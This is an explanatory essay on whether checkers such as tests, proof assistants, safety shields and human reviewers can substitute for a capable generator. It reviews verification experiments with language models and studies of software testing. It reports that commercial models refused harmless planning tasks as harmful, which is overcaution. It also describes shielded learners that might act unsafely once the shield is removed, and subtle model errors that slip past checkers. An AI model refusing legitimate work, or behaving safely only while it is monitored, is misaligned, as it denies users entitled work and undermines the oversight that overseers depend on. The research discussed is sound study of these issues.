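Natural selection is the strongest example for the replacement objection. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the organism, and most don't. Yet over more than three billion years, selection among them has produced eyes, wings and brains. Mutation, the generator here, has no foresight, and the apparent design comes from keeping the variants that work.

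In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about human thought. He claimed that blind variation and selective retention are fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge" (quoted in Cziko's *Without Miracles*). Campbell reasoned that people who go beyond existing knowledge can't know in advance which way to go, so they have to try things and keep what works. If he was right, human ideas also depend heavily on selection.

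How well selection works depends on the problem, as one of Cziko's examples shows. A thief with a stolen bank card may have to try all 10,000 four-digit PINs, because each wrong guess rules out only itself. If the cash machine showed which digits were correct, he could enter 0000, 1111, 2222 and so on, and need at most ten tries. Evolution can similarly build complex organs because small improvements survive and later ones add to them.

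Even when small improvements survive, selection can get stuck. Suppose a low dose of a drug lowers blood pressure a little, a high dose lowers it a lot, and doses in between do almost nothing. A doctor who starts low, makes small changes, and keeps only improvements will settle on the low dose. Selection is also limited to the available options, just as trying all ten keys on a ring won't open a door if none of them fits the lock.

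Cziko himself thinks Campbell goes too far if he means that every process that produces a good fit works by selection. A locksmith can put a blank key into a lock, look at the marks the lock leaves on it, and file the key to match, without trying many keys. Neural networks can also improve this way through backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a network's connections to reduce its errors. But Cziko adds that any such method must have come from an earlier process of variation and selection.

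Much also depends on what "blind" means. Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings. Variation is random if every variant is equally likely, undirected if a variant's usefulness doesn't make it more likely to occur, and unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether it is worthwhile. Mutations are undirected. She argues that scientific hypotheses are unjustified but not undirected, because scientists' knowledge steers them towards good guesses. When August Kekulé proposed that the benzene molecule was a ring, he couldn't be sure he was right, but he drew on years of work in chemistry rather than picking from every conceivable shape.

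In the formula for repeated attempts, knowledge like Kekulé's raises p. Kronfeldner cites similar evidence from research on computer creativity. Even EURISKO, a program that relied relatively little on expertise in any one field, needed a lot of specialist knowledge to avoid producing masses of nonsense. A checker could have discarded the nonsense, but producing and checking it would still have taken resources.

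Campbell might have accepted much of this. Simonton, long the theory's main defender in psychology, admits in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) that he was the one who called the theory Darwinian and equated "blind" with "random". Campbell never said that variations had to be random, and he didn't cite Darwin.

Simonton now scores an idea's creativity by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how original it is, how useful it is, and how little its creator knew beforehand about its usefulness. An idea with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gets about 0.41. If its creator had known for certain that it would work, it would get zero. So creative ideas need testing, but this follows partly from Simonton's definition. The definition also gives no reason to think that all sources of ideas are equally good.

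The analogy with evolution has another limit. Organisms that survive become the parents of the next generation, so selection changes the source of new variants. When a clerk rejects a refund, the agent that proposed it does not change.

### Discovery and justification

The usual reply to the replacement objection, that a checker can't supply the ability to produce answers, resembles an old distinction in the philosophy of science. Hans Reichenbach coined the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in 1938 to separate the way scientific theories actually develop from their rational reconstruction (Aufrecht 2010, *Values in Science*). Philosophers now mostly use the terms to separate thinking of a theory from testing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. Many people had already come to accept during the 19th century that an idea's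 merit doesn't depend on how someone arrived at it.

Karl Popper, who is also associated with the distinction, thought that criticism eliminates false theories rather than improving them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* notes. Popper's critic therefore resembles a checker that only accepts or rejects. But like Campbell, Popper also thought that new hypotheses come from blind variation. So someone can accept that testing an idea is different from having it and still think that progress comes mostly from testing.

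Sometimes the checker deserves much of the credit for a discovery. Thomas Edison needed a lamp filament that met several requirements at once, and many candidates failed at least one, such as durability. Thinking of another material to try was probably the easy part, whereas the hard part for Kekulé was thinking of the ring structure of benzene. The distinction between discovery and justification applies equally to both cases, so we can't use it to decide how much credit the checker deserves.

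The distinction between discovery and justification doesn't always separate two people or two parts of a system. Kronfeldner points out that Kekulé used the same knowledge of chemistry to think of the ring and to judge it. *Scientific Discovery* describes the view of the 19th-century philosopher William Whewell that a scientist makes a discovery only by having a "happy thought", working it out by connecting it to the facts, and then verifying it. *The Debates of the Distinction Between Context of Discovery and Justification* goes further and argues, following the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, that nobody can defend the distinction once the history of science counts as part of scientific research. On Whewell's view, an AI system that writes a proof and the proof assistant that accepts it both contribute to the discovery.

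### Blocking bad outputs

People can use a checker to block bad outputs, to choose among several outputs, or to train the generator. Only training changes the generator.

Blocking makes a system more reliable but doesn't increase its ability. In the earlier example with the 10% generator, the checker cut wrong answers from 900 to 90, which could be very valuable, but it also blocked five right ones.

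If a checker blocks a command to an aircraft, something else has to fly the plane. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a solution called the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper. It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program, BubbleSort, is correct, but can't verify a much faster one. The system gives the list to the fast program, which may rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. The system then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, BubbleSort sorts the list instead. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons. A good fast program needs around 20 million,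 and BubbleSort may need 500 billion.

The final list is always correct, even if the unverified "program" is a person sorting by hand. The replacement objection is therefore right about correctness, which doesn't depend on the generator. But only the fast program can make the system fast. If engineers swapped it for a useless one, the system would be slower than BubbleSort alone, because it would run the useless program first.

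Machines that move are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the correct one. Simplex therefore checks whether a command from the complex controller might make the system unstable. If so, it rejects the command. Otherwise, it accepts the command without confirming that it is correct. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is sophisticated and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within the range where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

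A shield is a similar safeguard for reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield in advance from safety rules and a rough model of the environment. The shield then rules out any action that could lead to a violation later, even if the action looks harmless now. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

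One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and once open it must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 6 litres could arrive before it closes, so the shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also forces the valve open when the water gets too low. Between these limits, the learner can look for the pattern that uses the least energy. The shield contains no information about energy use, so any skill at saving energy must come from the learner.

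In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of the safety rules without changing the learner's performance. Both tasks were small simulations with rules that were easy to write down. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If that model is wrong, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

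### Choosing among outputs and training the generator

In some of these experiments, the learner submitted a ranked list of actions and the shield picked the first safe one. Choosing among outputs like this can improve results in the same way as repeated attempts with a checker. It still leaves p unchanged, so if the shop stops using the checker, the agent is right as often as it was before. If no action on the list is safe, the shield has to supply its own and so acts as a second generator, like the clerk who rewrites the agent's proposals.

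Training, by contrast, can improve the agent itself. Suppose the shop trains its next agent on the proposals the clerk approved, and the share of right proposals rises from 10% to 30%. The new agent needs about three attempts per success instead of ten, even when the clerk is away. Part of that ability came from the clerk's judgements, so the replacement objection is partly right here.

It is only partly right because the clerk's approvals contain very little information. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so a thousand verdicts carry no more than about 125 characters of plain text. The agent could already read emails and look up orders, and it has to apply what it learns to complaints the clerk has never seen. If none of its proposals had been right, the clerk would have had nothing to approve. A system that learns from millions of verdicts may gain considerably more from its checker.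 If people have to give all those verdicts, Sutton's worry about human bottlenecks applies.

A learner can also be trained with a checker and still depend on it afterward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of updating a learner when a shield replaces its unsafe action with a safe one. One penalizes the unsafe proposal, which teaches the learner to avoid such actions. The other gives the unsafe proposal the reward that the safe replacement earned. The second method doesn't discourage unsafe proposals, because the shield always corrects them, so the learner might carry them out if the shield were removed.

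The learner may propose unsafe actions after training even if it was punished during training, so the shield has to stay with or without punishment. Punishment can also lead to worse results. In one test, a robot had to visit two areas of a grid without hitting the walls or another robot. Only a version that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route.

When the rules change, developers can replace a separate shield and keep the learner, because the shield treats the learner as a black box and steps in only when a violation would otherwise follow. If they build the specification into the training process instead, they have to retrain the learner for each new version of the rules, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) notes.

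Training also passes on the checker's mistakes. With the checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and a generator that is right 1% of the time, about 91% of the accepted answers are wrong. A generator trained on them would mostly learn the errors that this checker misses. If the shop's clerk approves any refusal that quotes the returns policy, the next agent will learn to quote the policy whenever it refuses a refund, even when the customer is owed one.

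## Experiments that pair AI models with checkers

Researchers can test whether almost any generator would do as well with the same checker by keeping the checker fixed and changing the model. They can also keep the model fixed and change the checker to see how much the checker adds. Most of these experiments use programming, planning, mathematics or exam questions, because researchers can be fairly confident which answers are right.

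### Repeated attempts at programming problems

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) varied the number of attempts a model made at each problem. One task was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems users had reported in open-source software. The model has to edit the code, and the project's automated tests check whether the repair works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it produced at least one passing repair for 56% of them. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

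The tests more than tripled the model's score, but it still had not solved 44% of the problems after 250 attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard for the model, 25 attempts would have been enough to solve about 99%. The gain was much smaller because the model could repair some faults fairly often and others almost never.

Brown and colleagues also tested different models. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family produced no program that passed the same tests in the same number of attempts, although the largest has about six times as many parameters as Gemma-2B. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on less code.

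When two models can both do a task at all, a checker can make the cheaper one the better value. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 with five attempts per problem. With one attempt per problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, and GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

The quality of the checker matters just as much. On a sample of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave at least one right answer to 82.9% within 100 attempts and to 98.4% within 10,000. A checker with the answer key would have found all of these right answers. Brown and colleagues tried methods that work without a key, such as taking the most common answer or using a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the score of the most improved method only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

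### When the tests miss bugs

On SWE-bench Lite, the same tests were used to select repairs and to grade them, so a faulty repair that passed counted as a success. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) instead selected programs with the few tests that come with HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and graded the accepted ones with HumanEval+, which adds many more tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program converted every number to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

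Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those the tests accepted. Some models' accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let these models match it. Every model faced the same tests, so the difference came from the generators. This is strong evidence against the claim that almost any generator would be good enough. However, the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would let weaker models get closer to stronger ones.

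Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts a model should make when wrong programs do harm. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, none of the four models in this analysis should have made more than five attempts, even if attempts took no compute. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When errors do enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero. For the refund shop, this would mean passing a complaint to a person after a few rejected proposals instead of letting the agent try until one passes.

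### Planning with a reliable checker

Planning tasks allow much better checking. In Blocksworld, a standard test, the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. A program called VAL can follow a plan step by step, find any illegal move and check whether the last step reaches the goal.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models should guess plans and leave the checking to programs like VAL. In LLM-Modulo, the checker returns the errors in a rejected plan to the model, which then tries again. The system outputs only plans that pass VAL, so they are correct whichever model produced them, as long as the formal description of the task is correct.

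The chance of getting a plan does depend on how well the model guesses. The system solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds, but only about 10% when the researchers disguised the same tasks by renaming the objects and actions. The new names made the model's guesses worse but made no difference to VAL, which checks the disguised plans just as easily.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) then tested two OpenAI models, o1-mini and the stronger o1-preview, in the same kind of loop. The table gives the share of tasks each solved.

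| Task | o1-mini alone | o1-mini with checker | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, long plans | 0.9% | 10% | 24% | 98% |
| Sokoban | 11% | 13% | 13% | 44% |
| Graph colouring, hard | 50% | 84% | 64% | 94% |
| Travel planning | 2% | 41% | 10% | 65% |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 1% | 3.5% | 4% | 15.5% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, o1-mini solved 6 of the 55 puzzles without the checker and o1-preview solved 7. With the checker, o1-mini solved one more and o1-preview solved 17 more. The stronger model had seven rounds and the weaker one four, but Valmeekam and colleagues generally stopped when the scores levelled off, so extra rounds would probably not have closed the gap. In graph colouring and travel planning, however, the weaker model with a checker easily beat the stronger model without one.

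The checker's explanations may have helped as well. If the long Blocksworld tasks had been equally hard, seven independent attempts by o1-preview would have solved about 85% of them, but it actually solved 98%. A checker that explains its rejections does more than one that only rejects, though less than one that rewrites the proposal. Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't tell how the models used the explanations, because OpenAI hides the models' reasoning.

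*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) varied both the model and the checkers. To succeed, a travel plan had to meet every constraint, such as the traveller's budget. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1.1% of plans succeeded when only their format was checked, and 5% succeeded with all the checks on. With GPT-4-Turbo and all the checks, 20.6% succeeded. Adding the other checks and switching to GPT-4-Turbo each multiplied the success rate by a little over four.

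### What newer models have changed

Since then, models have become much better at planning on their own. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks, some of which need more than 1,000 steps. It used VAL to mark the plans, not to help the models improve them. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. The checker was the same throughout, so it can't explain the rise from 0 to 245.

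Disguising the tasks also reduced performance less than it did in 2024. With random strings for names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 dropped to 152 and GPT-4.1 to zero. Gemini may have relied partly on memory, since its written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight kinds of task from their structure alone. But it did almost as well as before on the other four.

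In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 tasks in Blocksworld and all 48 in a second domain. The better of two conventional planners solved 22 in Blocksworld and 31 in the second domain within its five-minute limit. The researchers had chosen these tasks to overload conventional planners, so the comparison favours GPT-5.2.

Kambhampati and colleagues were therefore right about the models of 2024, but the claim in their title no longer holds. Their argument for an external checker holds up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, and without VAL or a similar checker, a user would have no reliable way to tell which plans were wrong.

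### Proof checkers

Lean, a proof assistant used by mathematicians, is as strict a checker as VAL. Brown and colleagues used it to check models' proofs for 130 problems that people had already translated into Lean's language. When each model had one attempt per problem, GPT-4o proved more of them than the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but with enough attempts the small model proved more than GPT-4o had in one.

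Lean made it possible to find a rare correct proof among thousands of failures without anyone reading them, but it wrote none of the proofs. It also can't check whether a translated problem means the same thing as the original, so whoever translates it has to get the meaning right. A proof written only in ordinary mathematical language must also be translated before Lean can check it.

Kambhampati and colleagues point to two mathematical systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch and AlphaGeometry, that also use an external program to evaluate a language model's guesses. They say FunSearch's developers considered the evaluator critical for avoiding plausible but flawed solutions.

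### Building a good checker from weak ones

Most questions can't be checked by a program like VAL or Lean, and human checkers are slow and expensive. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) tried to make one good checker out of 33 unreliable ones, some of them reward models and others language models acting as judges. Their system, Weaver, gives more weight to the checkers it estimates are more accurate. It bases these estimates mostly on how often the checkers agree, so it needs the right answers to only 1% of the questions. When two checkers make unrelated mistakes, they agree mostly when both are right, so a checker that often disagrees with the others is probably inaccurate.

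Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and the experiment compared ways of picking one answer. The scores are averages over four tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Way of picking the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
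| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

Averaging ten checkers added less than one point, while weighting them well added 19. The weighting put Llama slightly ahead of o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, which scored 86.7% with its first answer. Adding more checkers to Weaver helped less and less, because the checkers tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions.

This is one of the better results for the replacement objection. With the same generator, changing the checker improved results about as much as switching to a much better model. Moreover, three of the four tests are multiple choice. In 100 attempts a model may well choose the right option at least once by luck, and a checker that recognises it may be able to answer the question itself. Some of Weaver's checkers were as large as the model they were checking, and they are more like the teacher with the answer key than like Lean.

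### Better models make errors that are harder to catch

A checker's false acceptance rate can change when the model it checks changes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models as both generators and checkers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers judged each answer without seeing the correct one.

Checkers caught the errors of weak generators more easily than those of strong ones. They also recognised right answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones. A more capable checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. It made little difference on easy problems, and on the hardest ones extra ability helped only once a checker was already fairly capable.

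As a result, a checker can hide much of the difference between two models. When GPT-4o checked their answers, the gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model is right 50% of the time and a better one 80%. The checker accepts 95% of right answers from either, but it also accepts 10% of the first model's errors and 30% of the better model's, which are subtler. Then 90.5% of the first model's accepted answers are right, compared with 92.7% of the better model's, so the lead shrinks from 30 points to about two.

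Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models benefit less from checking, but they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that the checker caught. Both findings can be true, because a weak model makes more errors but each one may be easier to catch. Whether checking brings a weak model close to a strong one depends on which effect is larger. The number of errors mattered more with HumanEval's thin tests, but most of the gap between the two Gemma models disappeared when GPT-4o checked their answers.

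A measured error rate applies only to the checker and generator that were tested together. If the refund shop replaces its agent with a better model, it can't assume that the clerk will still catch 95% of the wrong refunds. The new model will probably make fewer of them, but they may look more convincing.

### Does training against a checker create new ability?

In all these experiments, the checker evaluated finished answers. Developers also use checkers in training, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, and a program compares its final answer with the known correct answer or runs tests on its code. Training then makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Many researchers credit this method with much of the progress of recent reasoning models.

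Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. They compared models before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than the trained version.

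Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find, and less likely to find some others. The six training algorithms they tested gave similar results. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, which carry far more information than yes-or-no verdicts, did let it solve new problems.

A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 problems less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. They also found the pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing.

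*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training in which the problems get harder as the model improves. The order could plausibly matter because a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost never earn a reward for it, so training on that problem teaches it almost nothing. If the model first trains on easier problems and some of the skill carries over, it may start to solve the hard one often enough to learn from it. Yue and colleagues don't rule this out. They limit their conclusion to current methods, call for better exploration, and note that reinforcement learning has produced new strategies in games such as Go.

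The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. Suppose an untrained model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set. After training, it has an 80% chance on 90% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model solves 99% of the set and the trained one 90%, so by Yue and colleagues' measure, training has narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. With one attempt, the untrained model solves 2% and the trained one 72%. The untrained model is therefore more useful to someone with a perfect checker and plenty of computing power, but nearly everyone else should prefer the trained one.

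The planning results partly support the other side. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains its large lead over GPT-4.1, which solved none of the disguised tasks. But the comparison doesn't settle the matter, because they didn't give GPT-4.1 hundreds of attempts at each task, and the two models may differ in many other ways.

If Yue and colleagues are right, their result weakens the replacement objection, because the checker changed how often the model used abilities it already had from earlier training on text. The objection is stronger if their critics are right, because then the checker's verdicts helped to produce new abilities.

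### What the checks cost

Running a model in a loop with a checker uses more computation, but it can still lower the cost of each correct answer. On the long Blocksworld tasks, o1-preview alone cost $52 and solved 26 of 110, or about $2 per solution. With the checker, it cost $139 and solved 108, or $1.29 per solution. In Sokoban, where the model improved less quickly, the loop raised the cost per solution from about $6 to $8.50.

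Checkers that are themselves large models can use far more computation than it takes to generate the answers they check. With all its checkers running, Weaver used about 35 times as much computation per question as generating the 100 answers did. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate Weaver's combined verdicts. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added only 0.57% to the computation needed to generate the answers. They trained and tested it on questions from the same sets, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

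Checkers also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues ran known correct programs through the CodeContests tests, which rejected at least one for 35 of 122 problems. Some tests accepted only one output when the problem allowed several. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a repair on one run and fail it on the next.

Safety checks on commercial models can make the same kind of mistake. Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't test Gemini 1.5 Pro on the disguised Blocksworld tasks because it refused them all as harmful. Both o1 models refused to plan meetings and flagged the requests as possible violations of OpenAI's terms. Two cases from 2024 are little evidence of how often this happens, and it isn't clear whether the models or separate filters were responsible, but in both, the refusals ruled out a whole category of harmless tasks. A low average refusal rate can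 hide this. If a filter wrongly blocks one request in 1,000, most users will never notice, but someone whose work resembles what the filter is meant to block may find the system useless.

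## Experiments and code records from software teams

Software teams are good for studying how checking affects speed, because their tools record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and when it went into use. The ideal experiment would make some teams test and review their work, forbid others to, and follow both for years, but few firms would agree to it. Researchers have instead randomised smaller choices, such as when programmers write their tests, or studied the records of teams that decided for themselves how to check their work.

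### Does it matter when programmers write tests?

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small automated test, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code, and repeats. Its advocates expect better software and faster work. Most experiments compare it with writing tests after the code.

The best-controlled experiments have mostly not shown these benefits. In *An External Replication on the Effects of Test-driven Development* (2016), Davide Fucci and colleagues repeated a randomised experiment from the University of Oulu in Finland. Twenty-one graduate students used both methods, and analysts at two other universities analysed the data without knowing which results came from which method. They found no significant difference in the quality of the programs, the students' productivity or the effort spent on testing. The original experiment hadn't found the promised benefits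 either. *Studying Test-Driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span* (2021) reports that, among 30 students, those who wrote tests first produced more tests, and their tests caught more faults, but their programs were no better and they worked no faster.

In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016), Fucci and colleagues recorded how 39 professionals worked on 82 programming tasks, including whether they wrote tests or code first and how long each cycle of coding and testing lasted. The order had no important influence, but programmers who worked in short, regular cycles tended to write more correct programs and deliver more per hour. This makes sense because someone who runs the tests every ten minutes has only ten minutes' work to search when one fails.

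All the programmers in these experiments tested their code, so the results can't show whether testing itself slows people down. They do suggest that testing early takes no more time than testing late. The experiments were also poorly suited to detecting the main benefit of testing. *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?* (2020) points out that researchers have mostly asked people to write new code. Tests are likely to save more time a year later, when a colleague changes the code and a failing test shows what the change has broken.

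### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they already knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

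Checking the AI's work probably accounts for part of the slowdown but not all of it. Screen recordings showed that the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of this work. Without those 11 minutes, and with nothing else changed, the task would still have taken 108 minutes. The developers could hardly have skipped the checking, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

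These results apply to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers in 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR writes the first result as a speedup of "-18%", which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged, although METR concludes that AI tools from late 2025 probably did make developers faster.

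METR doesn't trust the size of these estimates, because many developers and tasks never entered the trial. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, the most enthusiastic users refuse to work without AI, so they can't serve in a control group. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI would save them half a day, the trial measures only the tasks on which it saves less time. Experiments on checking could have the same problem, because a team that depends on its automated tests is unlikely to volunteer to work without them.

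Neither trial varied how much checking the developers had to do, so neither can show whether a stricter or looser review rule would have made them faster. Both trials do show that producing code with AI includes work that a count of generated lines leaves out.

### Four teams at Microsoft and IBM

The best-known evidence for early testing comes from company records. In *Realizing Quality Improvement through Test Driven Development* (2008), Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues studied three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that had adopted test-driven development. Relative to their size, the teams' products had 40% to 90% fewer defects than similar projects in the same companies. The teams estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer.

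These results don't necessarily conflict with Fucci's, because the comparisons differ. Fucci's students wrote tests under both methods, but the comparison projects at Microsoft and IBM may have tested less, so the improvement could come from more testing rather than earlier testing. The teams may also have had better managers or easier products than the projects they were compared with. The defect figures come from records, but the figures for extra time are estimates by people who had chosen the method.

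Even if the figures are right, they don't show whether the teams saved time overall. In the earlier break-even example, a version took five days to build and one in five had a fault. Suppose test-driven development reduces the share of faulty versions by the same percentage as it reduced defects. In the best case, it adds 0.75 of a day and prevents 90% of the faults, so it saves time if a late repair takes more than about 4 days. In the worst case, it adds 1.75 days and prevents 40% of the faults, so it saves time only if a late repair takes more than about 22 days.

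### Do late repairs really cost more?

Many software engineers believe that faults become far more expensive to repair the longer they stay in a system. They reason that one wrong sentence in the requirements can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with wrong tests and manuals. A famous chart in Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) shows the cost rising steeply from one phase of a project to the next.

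Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the evidence and found that nearly every citation led to Boehm's book or his related work. Boehm's chart drew on large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s, when programmers still used punched cards. Later reports varied widely. At a workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM said that repairs after delivery on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, respectively. NASA's Johnson Space Flight Center reported that certain less serious defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. In most cases, other researchers can no longer obtain the underlying data.

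The value of a check depends heavily on which of these figures applies. With NASA's figures, a check that catches three quarters of faults when one version in five is faulty saves less than three minutes of repair work per version. If an early repair takes one hour and a late one takes 137, the same check saves more than 20 hours per version.

Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014. They compared the time people spent resolving an issue with the number of phases between its introduction and its repair. In the overwhelming majority of their results, a longer delay did not significantly increase the time spent. They suggest that better programming languages and tools have made old code easier to change, so delay may now increase resolution time only in certain kinds of projects.

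Their test was demanding in one respect, because they defined "very much more" difficult to mean that the effort in a later phase exceeds the sum of the efforts in all earlier phases. If a repair took 2 hours in each of three phases and 5 hours in the fourth, the last repair would take two and a half times as long as each earlier one but would not meet that definition. They also report that later repairs weren't consistently longer, which is harder to attribute to a strict definition.

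All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a method for planning and recording software work. The employer of two of the paper's authors developed and promotes the method. Menzies and colleagues argue that it mostly improves record-keeping and could hardly have removed such a widespread problem. But teams that keep such detailed records may also be unusually careful, and careful teams may write code that is easier to repair. The result is therefore less certain for a team that keeps poor records and rarely tests.

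The study seriously weakens the claim that early checking always saves more repair time than it takes. If late and early repairs take equally long, a check saves no repair time, however many faults it catches. This supports the speed objection for teams that can repair faults quickly and cheaply, such as those that can replace a faulty web page in minutes.

It does much less to support releasing products unchecked, because Menzies and colleagues measured only the work of fixing the software, not the harm a fault does before it is fixed. If the shop's refund agent has a bug that lets fraudsters collect twice, a programmer may need the same two hours to fix it before launch or six months later, but by then the shop may have lost thousands of dollars.

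### When AI writes most of the code

AI tools have since made code much faster to write. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on review in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, using records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told the developers to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

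The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the measure the company had chosen, rose by a factor of 2.31. Other changes at the company account for some of this growth. After controlling for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods give average gains of 14% to 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

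Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by changing how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

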